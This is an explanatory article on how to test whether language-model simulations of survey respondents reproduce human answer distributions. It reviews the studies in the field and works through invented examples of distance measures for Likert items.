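# Judging whether language model simulations of survey respondents match real response distributions

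## Simulated survey respondents and what it means for them to match

A simulated respondent is a set of survey answers that a language model gives in the role of a person described to it. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers, pollsters and companies use simulated respondents because they are faster and cheaper than people. A group of simulated respondents is called a silicon sample. The industry also calls them synthetic respondents, or digital twins when each one copies a particular real person.

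Anyone who relies on simulated survey answers needs to know whether simulated respondents choose the answer options in the same proportions as real people. Checking this requires real survey answers for comparison (the human reference) and a rule for measuring the difference.

### Making a simulated respondent

The analyst first gives the model a persona, a short description such as "a 45-year-old married woman with a bachelor's degree, politically moderate, living in the United States". The analyst then adds a survey question with its answer options and an instruction to answer as this person would, records the option the model returns, and moves on to the next persona. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which each call to the model counts as one draw from the answers such a person might give,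 and the pooled draws become an estimate for the population.

Personas vary in detail. Many studies copy the traits of real survey participants so that the mix of ages, incomes and regions matches theirs. Others supply the transcript of a long interview or a life story that a model wrote.

An analyst can also ask the model directly what share of a population would choose each option. This is estimation, while collecting many individual answers is emulation. The two methods can give very different results. In one demonstration in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model that had to pick one outcome per call gave the same answer 200 times in a row, but when asked for the distribution, it correctly put the split at 70 to 30. However, even accurate estimates of these shares don't show which answers go together in the same person, as Hou and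 Wang (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*.

### Who uses simulated respondents

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), distinguishes three uses of simulated respondents. Some researchers test a questionnaire on them to find broken question paths and ambiguous wording before any human sees it. Others use them to fill gaps in human data, for instance in a demographic group with few participants. Some vendors sell samples with no humans in them, which the task force considers particularly risky. Even supporters of simulation tend to favor starting with cautious uses. *Position* (2025) argues that simulations are ready for pilot and exploratory studies, and that wider use may follow.

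CVS Health, an American pharmacy chain, used 400,000 digital twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Simile, a start-up that builds such twins, says they are 85–99% accurate. Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs tested simulated consumers against 57 surveys on personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The models responded in free text, which the team converted into points on a rating scale. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the simulated answers recovered the human ranking of the products at about 90% of the reliability that people show when they take the same survey twice.

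The practice has met resistance in politics. 50+1 (2026), a site that aggregates polls, declined to collect the "polls" that companies such as Aaru make from artificial agents. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) now reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from humans. In November 2026 Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic and human data with the results of 14 races. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root mean square error), while same-day polling averages missed it by 6.4. Verasight sells access to human panels, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the test had the merit of using election results, which are a matter of record.

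Most survey questions have no such record. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts, and observes that a count of ballots is much more real than the percentage of people who would vote for a candidate today. For opinions, the only available check is usually another survey, which has its own errors because some people can't be reached, some refuse to answer, and some misunderstand the question.

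### Likert items and response distributions

A Likert item is a survey question with an ordered scale of answers, typically a statement with options from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Because the answers are ordered, a simulated answer of 4 is closer to a true answer of 5 than a simulated answer of 1 is. However, the step from 3 to 4 may not represent the same difference in agreement as the step from 4 to 5.

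The response distribution of an item, also called its marginal distribution, is the share of a population choosing each option, for example 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15% on a five-point scale. It contains more information than the average. If half of a town strongly disagrees with a plan and half strongly agrees, the average answer is 3, the same as if everyone were neutral.

### The first claim and the first strong counter-evidence

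Lisa Argyle and colleagues opened the field with *Out of One, Many* (2023). It tested whether GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could reproduce the votes reported in the American National Election Studies, a major survey of US voters. For each human participant, they wrote a first-person backstory from that person's answers on traits such as race, age, ideology and party, and had the model complete a sentence about how the person voted. For 2012, the average probability of voting for Mitt Romney was 0.391 among the simulated respondents and 0.404 among the humans. For Donald Trump, the simulated average was 0.432 against 0.477 among the humans in 2016, and 0.472 against 0.412 in 2020. Across individual participants, simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.90 or above in all three years.

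In a harder test, Argyle and colleagues gave the model eleven of a person's real answers and had it supply a twelfth. The strength of association between items, measured from 0 to 1, differed from that in the human data by 0.026 on average. They call this kind of match algorithmic fidelity, meaning the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in a model mirror those in human groups.

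These results are impressive for a 2020 model, but both tests were easier than they look. Party and ideology are almost enough to predict a person's vote. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, cite a follow-up in which GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from over 90% to slightly over 60% when the personas left out those two traits. In the twelve-answer test, eleven of the answers were human, so the result could not show that a model can produce a whole coherent set by itself.

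James Bisbee and colleagues supplied the first strong counter-evidence in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They built personas from 7,530 participants in the same election survey and had ChatGPT answer 30 times for each. The questions were "feeling thermometers", ratings from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) of groups such as Republicans, Muslims or immigrants. Every simulated mean fell within one standard deviation of the human mean, but on many questions the simulated answers clustered far more tightly than the human ones, a fault known as range restriction.

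Too little spread in simulated answers can lead researchers to survey too few people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people a researcher would need to detect a change in hostility between the parties. They got 33 from the simulated data and almost ten times as many from the human data. The simulated data also misrepresented relationships between variables. When the team predicted the ratings from personal traits such as age and income, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from their human counterparts, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. The same prompt also produced different answers in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI updated the model.

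Later work has looked for the sources of such variation. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), from Argyle's own group, compared six open-source models with and without the additional training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) tested how conclusions change when an analyst varies the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the detail of the personas or the presentation of the scales. The conclusions differed widely across 252 plausible configurations, so a good or bad result depends on the particular set-up as much as on the model.

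The dispute continues with the models of 2026. Vendors report high accuracy, but *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 still diverge meaningfully from human ones. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reported that AI gave poor estimates of public opinion in a Pew Research Center test.

### Four meanings of matching

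Part of the disagreement comes from the word "match", which can mean at least four things:

- **Individual match:** each simulated respondent gives the same answer as the person it stands for.
- **Distribution match:** for each question, the same share of simulated and real people choose each option.
- **Subgroup match:** the shares also agree within each group, such as renters or people over 65.
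- **Joint match:** the same combinations of answers occur within respondents, so that the joint distribution, the distribution of whole sets of answers, is the same.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A town asks its residents to rate two statements from 1 to 5: "The town needs more homes" (Q1) and "I would welcome new homes on my street" (Q2). Each row represents 250 people who give the same answers.

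| Respondents | Housing | Human Q1 | Human Q2 | Simulated Q1 | Simulated Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Renters | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B | Renters | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| C | Owners | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| D | Owners | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

On each question, a quarter of the humans choose 1, a quarter 2, a quarter 4 and a quarter 5, and the simulated respondents split the same way. The two response distributions match perfectly, so any distance between them is zero.

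Nothing else matches. No simulated answer equals the answer of the person being simulated. Human renters average 4.5 on both questions and human owners 1.5, but simulated renters average 2.5 and simulated owners 3.5, so the town would wrongly conclude that owners support building more than renters do. Every human agrees with both statements or with neither, while every simulated respondent agrees with exactly one. The correlation between the two questions is 0.8 among the humans and −0.8 in the simulation.

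An individual match on every question guarantees the other three kinds of match. A joint match guarantees a distribution match on each question. A subgroup match does too, if the groups have the right sizes. A distribution match guarantees none of the others. Hou and Wang explain how a simulation can contain errors and still produce the correct total. Suppose half of a town's residents rent, and 80% of renters and 20% of owners support a plan, so overall support is 50%. A simulation also produces 50% if 60% of its respondents are renters, 70% of those renters support the plan, and the correct 20% of owners do.

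The kind of match an analyst needs depends on the task. To forecast the result of one question, only the overall distribution has to match. To plan a health campaign for older patients, the answers have to match among older patients, and to study which attitudes go together, the combinations of answers have to match. Matching each individual's answers is the most demanding, and even people don't always match themselves. Hou and Wang cite a study by Park and colleagues in which 1,052 US adults repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Simulations matched people's answers 60.4% of the time when the model had only demographic traits, and 72.8% when it also had interviews and other survey answers from the same person.

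### Why the choice of metric matters

Each metric measures one of these meanings, so the choice of metric can change which simulator ranks best. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated 36 true and false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. They set aside 74 participants as a pilot sample and had several simulators predict the answers of the other 1,392. For each person, they computed discernment, the average rating of the true claims minus that of the false ones.

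Two of their simulators rank differently depending on the measure. The first was given five pilot participants as examples and answered all 36 items at once; the second was given no examples and answered one item at a time. The first had a smaller distance between simulated and human distributions of discernment (0.23 against 0.48, where lower is better). The second better reproduced how traits such as age and open-mindedness relate to discernment (0.80 against 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). It also tracked individuals better, with a correlation of 0.31 against 0.18. The second would therefore be more useful to a researcher studying who believes false claims, but someone who saw only the distances would choose the first.

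Metrics can rank simulators differently even under a single meaning of "match". A third simulator, trained on the pilot sample, had the highest correlation with individual discernment (0.37), but its average error per person was slightly larger than the second simulator's (0.61 against 0.58).

The choice also affects later simulators, because developers train models towards a target they can compute. Choi and colleagues describe how Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce the distribution of answers in each country, while Huang and colleagues (2025) targeted the shifts between subgroups. If the training target used only the distribution of answers to each question, the simulator of the invented town would already score perfectly, and training would not change it.

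An analyst first puts the human and simulated answers into comparable form, then chooses a measure that suits an ordered scale, either a distance between distributions or a score against individual human answers. The analyst then compares the result with baselines, most importantly the difference that two samples of real people would show by chance. Because a single score can hide problems, the analyst next checks subgroups, then the combinations of answers within respondents, and finally whether matching answers reveal anything about people's values.

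## Preparing the human and the simulated answers for comparison

Every metric compares two response distributions, and the analyst has to construct both. For the human distribution, the analyst decides how much weight to give each participant, how to handle missing answers and which survey to use. For the simulated distribution, the analyst chooses one of several ways to get a distribution from a language model. These choices can change the measured distance a great deal, even when the survey and the model stay the same.

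### Survey weights

The people who complete a survey rarely have the same mix of ages, incomes and regions as the population. Survey organisations correct for this by giving each participant a weight, a number that sets how much that person's answers count. *weightflow* (2026) describes a software package for this task and the usual steps. The analyst raises weights to make up for people who did not respond, then adjusts them so that the weighted counts match known population totals, such as the number of people under 35. The analyst may also cap extreme weights so that a few people don't dominate the result.

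Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants are under 35, but this group makes up 40% of the population. Each younger participant gets a weight of 2 (40% divided by 20%) and each older one a weight of 0.75 (60% divided by 80%). If 60% of the younger and 30% of the older participants agree with a statement, the unweighted share is 36% and the weighted share is 42%. A simulation that matched the population exactly would appear to be off by six percentage points if compared with the unweighted share.

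Hou and Wang therefore treat unweighted and weighted answers as different targets. Unweighted answers describe the people who took part, while weighted answers can describe the population if the adjustments are sound. Either target can be reasonable, but the real and simulated answers must have the same one. When each simulated respondent copies a real participant, it can take that participant's weight. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) did this with 1,500 personas. Personas from another source need their own weights. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) drew 1,000 personas from US census data and weighted them to match census totals and the political attitudes in earlier surveys.

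Unequal weights make a survey less precise. The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of people:

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, the weights sum to 200 × 2 + 800 × 0.75 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 200 × 4 + 800 × 0.5625 = 1,250. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,250 = 800, so the weighted percentages are about as precise as those from 800 people with equal weights. This formula is an approximation that treats the weights as unrelated to the answers. An analyst estimating how much of a distance is due to sampling error should use 800 rather than 1,000.

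### "Don't know", refusals and unusable answers

Models rarely answer "don't know", so how researchers treat this option can change the result. Morris asked Americans whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes. Among the human participants, 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to keep them, and 29% didn't know. The respondents simulated with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini split 59% to 41%, and none answered "don't know".

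If "don't know" counts as an option, the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences across options) is 0.31. If the analyst drops "don't know" and rescales the rest, the human split becomes 39% to 61% and the distance falls to 0.20. Either way, the simulation gets the majority wrong, but the smaller distance leaves out the simulation's failure to reproduce the uncertainty of nearly a third of the public. On approval of President Trump, only 3% of people answered "don't know," so the choice hardly matters. It is safest to compare the rates of "don't know" separately and then compare the distributions of the remaining answers.

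Even then, answers in the middle of the scale may remain somewhat ambiguous. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) cites work by Sturgis, Roberts and Smith on people who choose "neither agree nor disagree" to mean that they don't know.

Simulated data have missing answers too, because models sometimes refuse, write nonsense or ignore the required format. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, the share of simulated respondents with complete answers ranged from 21% to 100% across set-ups. The study treats refusals as part of a set-up's performance, since an analyst who drops them judges only the usable answers. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) counted invalid answers as wrong when scoring individuals, and excluded every set-up with more than 10% invalid answers when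 comparing distributions.

### Reversed scales

Some surveys code "strongly agree" as 1 and others code it as 5, and many questionnaires mix positively and negatively worded statements. The analyst has to code all items in the same direction, which on a five-point scale means replacing each answer x with 6 − x for items that run the other way.

A distance between the human and simulated distributions may not reveal that the answer scale was reversed. For example, reversing the distribution 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15% gives 15%, 25%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the total variation distance between the two is only 0.10. A simulation with every answer backwards would therefore seem quite accurate. The error shows up more clearly in correlations with other items, which change sign.

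The order of the options also affects the model's answers. Ahnert and colleagues presented the options in the original and the reversed order, with and without letters such as A and B, and measured how often the answers agreed (1 is perfect agreement). For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.74 when the model had to pick one of the valid options, but 0.27 when the team read the answer from the probabilities of the first word. Pollsters often randomise the order of the options for humans, and Morris did the same for the model.

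### The date of the survey and the training data

Opinions change, so a simulated answer may be outdated rather than wrong. A model's training data contain text from many years, so nobody knows which year's public a persona represents.

A second problem with old surveys is that the training data may contain the questionnaire or even the published results, so a model could score well by recalling the answers. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found stronger signs of such contamination for two widely cited questionnaires, one on personality and one on values, than for two less cited ones on moral foundations and dark personality traits. Recent data reduce the risk. Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the 2016–2024 waves of a US survey for this reason in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), though they consider it only a partial remedy. Ahnert and colleagues included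 the 2025 German election, held after the release of most of the models they tested.

New questions are a better test still, because people usually want a simulation to answer questions nobody has asked yet. Morris and colleagues had GPT-5.4 predict the answers to 16 questions. The average error was 2.1 percentage points on approval of Trump and 1.8 on voting intentions for Congress, which pollsters ask about regularly, but 12.8 on whether people had heard of events in Venezuela that happened after the model's training. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, invited researchers to submit questions in December 2025 and tested GPT-5.2 on 52 of them. The average error was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 for politics to 23.4 for health care.

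Both studies come from Verasight, which sells human surveys. Their results could reflect party loyalty as well as familiarity. GPT-5.2 was off by just 3.8 points on interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park, which is not a standard polling question. Party loyalty predicts the answer, and the personas included each person's party and 2024 vote. A fair test therefore needs new questions whose answers are hard to predict from party loyalty.

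### Four ways to obtain a simulated distribution

**Next-token probabilities.** A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The analyst shows the model a persona and a question with lettered options, reads the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. If the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.05, the total is 0.80 and the rescaled shares are 6.25%, 12.5%, 75% and 6.25%.

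This takes only one call per question, but the provider has to reveal the probabilities, and OpenAI's interface returns only the top 20 tokens. The first token may not be an answer, for example when the model begins with "My answer is". The probabilities also tend to concentrate on one or two options. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed this with a biased coin, where the next-token probabilities did not match the probability of heads even when the prompt stated it.

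**Repeated sampling over personas** is the usual form of emulation. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the analyst allows. If each of 100 personas has a 60% chance of agreeing, about 60 will agree when the model draws answers according to their probabilities, but all 100 will agree when it always gives the most likely answer. The number of draws also matters, because five draws can only produce shares in steps of 20%.

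**Stated percentages.** The analyst can ask the model for the percentage of the whole population that would give each answer, as in estimation, or ask for the probabilities of each persona's answers and average them over all personas, as Morris and colleagues did. The analyst rescales or discards any set of percentages that doesn't sum to 100.

**Free text mapped to the scale.** The model answers in its own words, without seeing the options. The analyst then converts the text into a point on the scale, using a second model to classify it or measuring its similarity to a set of reference answers. This avoids bias towards a particular letter or position, but conversion errors carry over into the distribution. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tested the similarity method on 69 short texts. The method gave the expected rating in 33% to 90% of cases, depending on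 the topic, and a single researcher had set those expected ratings.

### The purchase-intent study

The best-known use of free text is a study of simulated consumers by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed each simulated consumer a product and asked how likely they would be to buy it. They converted the written reply into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared it with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The more similar the reply was to a statement, the more probability the corresponding point received. The researchers averaged the results over six sets of statements so that they depended less on any particular wording.

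When the team asked for a number instead, the models mostly answered 3, while most humans had answered 4 or 5. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, GPT-4o's simulated distribution scored 0.26 against the human one with direct ratings and 0.88 with the embedding method.

The figure of "90% of test–retest reliability" is based on the average purchase intent for each product. Maier and colleagues correlated the simulated averages with the human ones across the 57 surveys. Even averages from two human samples would not correlate perfectly, because the products were very similar in appeal, with averages that had a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. To estimate the highest correlation they could expect, the team randomly split the human participants of each survey in half 2,000 times and correlated the averages of the two halves. They then divided the simulated correlation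 by this maximum. If the human halves correlated at 0.70, for example, a simulated correlation of 0.63 would count as 90%.

Nobody took a survey twice, and the figure concerns the ranking of products rather than individual people or response distributions. A simulation could rate every product exactly one point too low without lowering the figure. Direct ratings reached about 80% despite their unrealistic distributions. The opposite happened when the team removed the demographic traits from the prompts for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The similarity of the distributions reached 0.91, but the correlation fell from 92% of the ceiling to 50%. The model rated nearly everything 4 or 5, as humans do, but no longer distinguished well between products. A company choosing which product to launch would do better with the simulation whose distributions were less realistic.

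### Knowing a distribution and simulating it

Models are often better at describing a distribution than at producing answers that follow it. Meister and colleagues tested five models of the GPT-4 generation on questions about politics, global issues and books. They compared the percentages each model stated with a sequence of 30 simulated answers it wrote in a single response. For Anthropic's Opus, the average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.226 with stated percentages and 0.325 with the sequence, an increase of 44%. The increase for the other models ranged from 9% to 35%. Part of the increase comes from the small number of answers, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

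Next-token probabilities did worse than a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share. GPT-4's distance was 0.550, compared with 0.363 for the uniform guess. Rescaling the probabilities to make them less extreme reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.273 but barely helped Llama 3. Stated percentages were the most accurate. On two of the three question sets, GPT-4's distance was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people who guessed the opinions of others. The human guesses are a low standard, because people are known to be poor at guessing what their political opponents think.

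In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue that the distinction between emulation and estimation explains much of the disagreement about simulated respondents. They also distinguish base models, which have only learned to continue text, from post-trained models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and act as helpful assistants. They tested three pairs of these models on 59 four-option questions about economic issues from a September 2019 Pew Research Center survey. Each model simulated the US public as a whole and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

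For emulation, each model generated 100 free-text answers per question and group. Base models continued an interview in which the participant had just mentioned, for example, being a Democrat, while post-trained models were instructed to answer as such a person. Another model then assigned each answer to one of the four options, and its choices matched a human expert's in 74% of 200 test cases. For estimation, the models output the percentages directly. The table gives the average distance from the human answers, where lower is better. Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance also accounts for how many steps apart the options are.

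| Model | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.492 | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.605 | 0.248 | 0.415 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.603 | 0.372 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.460 | 0.274 | 0.443 |
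| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.347 | 0.427 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | 0.267 | – | – |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

Base models were better at emulation in every pair. Post-trained models were better at estimation, except in the smallest pair, where the two were nearly equal. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger post-trained model, had the most accurate estimates by far. But Pew published the survey results in 2020, so the model's estimates may partly reflect memorization.

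The base models' success at emulation is relative. Their total variation distances of 0.248 to 0.274 are close to the 0.271 of a uniform guess. They clearly beat a uniform guess on the Wasserstein distance, so their misplaced answers were usually close to the right option. The comparison also leaves out the 13% to 21% of their answers that the judge couldn't use.

Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the distance between every pair of groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, in the human and the simulated data. Base models shrank these distances to about 70% of their real size, and post-trained models roughly doubled them. Base models also reproduced more accurately which groups are close together and which are far apart, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models.

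Answers from post-trained models shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases as those from base models. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training leaves the model with a single assistant character, which imitates all the others. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training makes output less random. The experiment may overstate this repetition for typical silicon samples, because all 100 answers for a group came from the same one-trait persona. With 100 different personas, some variety would come from the personas themselves. It is unclear whether the pattern holds for the largest models, since their developers don't release the base versions.

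### Which method gives the closest match

Ahnert and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing eight methods with ten open models and four political surveys, for a total of 32 million simulated answers. Three of the methods used token probabilities. Three others restricted the model to a fixed format, in which it picked an option, reasoned before picking one, or stated a probability for each option. In the last two, the model answered freely and then classified its own answer, either as one option or as a set of probabilities.

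Having the model state probabilities produced distributions that matched the human ones well within subgroups on three of the four surveys. Having it pick a single valid option predicted individuals' answers well. The team advises against using token probabilities and found no consistent benefit from having the model reason first. However, Morris and colleagues reduced GPT-5.4's average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points by having it reason through each persona's traits before stating probabilities, so the effect of reasoning may depend on the model and the prompt.

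Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, also found that stated percentages matched best. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, stated percentages averaged 81.1 across three surveys and repeated sampling averaged 64.0, although the sampling used only five draws. When the team corrected the simulated distributions with a formula fitted to human answers to other questions, the scores rose to 86.2 and 84.7 respectively, which almost closed the gap. An analyst who has some human data may gain more from such a correction than from changing the method.

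*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) argues that stated percentages don't describe what a model does when it answers a question. For three models, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the most likely next token on 37% of World Values Survey questions. The stated distributions were also slightly flatter than the human ones, and a flat distribution can score well by accident. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was one of the closest matches to one model's stated distributions, even though that model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. The match was close because Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options.

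Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mix of the two distributions. Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the mix agreed with the most likely next token 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for stated percentages alone. But the total variation distance from human answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. The mix is therefore worth using only to learn how the model will behave as a respondent, since the stated percentages are closer to the population's.

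### How much the set-up can change the result

Since so many choices are defensible, an analyst could try several and report the most flattering result. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* measured how much results can vary with these choices. It tested 252 configurations across nine models. Each configuration simulated the same 85 people on two scales, one measuring belief in a just world and the other feelings towards Black and white Americans.

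For belief in a just world, the Wasserstein distance mostly ranged from 0.04 to 0.36, while two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.05 on average. Some configurations were therefore as close to the human sample as another group of humans would be, while others were several times further away. A good match on one scale did not predict a good match on the other. The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among the humans but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations. The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people, but that uncertainty cannot explain why configurations that simulated the same people differed so much.

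The same study repeated the twelve-answer test of Argyle and colleagues with 66 configurations. The pattern of associations between items correlated with the human pattern at 0.72 in the original data and at 0.23 to 0.84 in the new configurations. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found severe sensitivity to prompt wording. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* reports that a prompt change that helps predict individuals can make the overall distribution worse.

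An analyst can guard against this by fixing the measure of success in advance, choosing the configuration on one part of the human data, and testing it on the rest. The human sample has to be large enough for this to work. With the 85 participants, the configuration that best matched the correlation between the two scales in the first half of the sample had an error of 0.003 there, but 0.381 in the second half. With 500 participants in the repeat of Argyle's test, the best configuration correlated with the human pattern at 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second.

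## Distances between answer distributions, with and without the order of the scale

Before choosing a measure of success, an analyst needs to know which errors each measure treats as large. The first row of this invented example shows how real people answer a five-point item, and three simulations each get that distribution wrong in a different way.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
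| Humans | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Simulation A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 moves from 3 to 4 |
| Simulation B | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 moves from 1 to 5 |
| Simulation C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 moves from 3 to 4 |

In A, a tenth of the respondents are misplaced by one step on the scale. In B, a tenth are also misplaced, but from one end of the scale to the other. In C, four tenths are misplaced by one step.

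### Total variation

If p_k is the share of humans who choose option k and q_k is the simulated share, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ × Σ |p_k − q_k|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. It equals the smallest share of respondents who would have to change their answer to make the two distributions match. The distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10 for A, also 0.10 for B, and 0.40 for C.

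Total variation gives A and B the same distance because it ignores the order of the options. That would be reasonable if the options were five political parties. On a scale of agreement, however, B misrepresents strong opponents as strong supporters, while A only shifts some neutral people slightly towards agreement.

### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon

The Kullback-Leibler divergence comes from information theory. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the human and the simulated share, weighted by the human share:

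KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_k × log₂(p_k / q_k)

Here P is the human distribution and Q the simulated one. The penalty depends on ratios, so underestimating an option by half increases the divergence more than underestimating it by a tenth, regardless of what the options mean. For A the divergence is 0.05. For B it is infinite because the first term is 0.10 × log₂(0.10 / 0). It is also infinite for C, which leaves option 3 empty.

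Simulations often leave options empty, especially when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Analysts can avoid an infinite divergence by replacing the zero with a small number, but then the result depends on that number. For B, the divergence is about 0.57 with a replacement value of 0.001 and 1.56 with 0.000001. Swapping the two distributions also changes the result. KL(Q‖P) is only 0.20 for B, because it gives zero weight to options that no simulated respondent chooses.

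The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS divergence = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is above zero wherever either distribution is, so the result is always finite. It is also symmetric, and with logarithms to base 2 it lies between 0 and 1. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance.

For A, B and C, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.012, 0.062 and 0.275, and the distance is 0.112, 0.250 and 0.525. Unlike total variation, Jensen-Shannon separates A from B, but not because B's respondents move further along the scale. A fourth simulation, D, shows this. It moves 0.10 from option 1 to option 2, so its respondents are off by a single step, as in A, yet its distance is 0.239, almost as high as B's. B and D have similar distances because nobody chooses option 1 in either. D's is slightly lower because option 2 was more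 popular than option 5 to begin with, so the same addition changes it less in relative terms.

"JSD" can mean either the divergence or the distance. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the divergence, while *CultureBank* (2024) and *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) use it for the distance. For simulation B, the divergence is 0.062 and the distance 0.250 with base-2 logarithms, or 0.043 and 0.208 with natural logarithms. Many studies subtract the value from 1 to get a similarity, which would be 0.94 or 0.75 with base 2. Readers need to check the formula before comparing two studies.

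When the categories have no order, total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence often lead to the same conclusion. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared labels assigned by models and humans. On the detailed labels, the combined models were almost as close to the humans as groups of humans were to each other by both measures. The models differed from the humans by 0.49 in total variation and 0.39 in Jensen-Shannon divergence, compared with 0.45 and 0.35 between groups of humans, and 0.75 and 0.69 between a randomised baseline and the humans.

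### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance counts how far the misplaced answers have to travel. On a scale with K equally spaced options, it compares the cumulative distributions, where F(k) is the share of respondents who choose option k or lower:

W = |F_P(1) − F_Q(1)| + … + |F_P(K − 1) − F_Q(K − 1)|

The human cumulative shares at the first four options are 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90. B's are 0.00, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80, so the gap is 0.10 at each of the four cut points, and the gaps add up to a distance of 0.40. This equals the share of misplaced respondents multiplied by the four steps each has to move. A and C each have a gap at only one cut point, so their distances are the sizes of those gaps, 0.10 for A and 0.40 for C.

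| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Kullback-Leibler, KL(P‖Q) | 0.05 | infinite | infinite |
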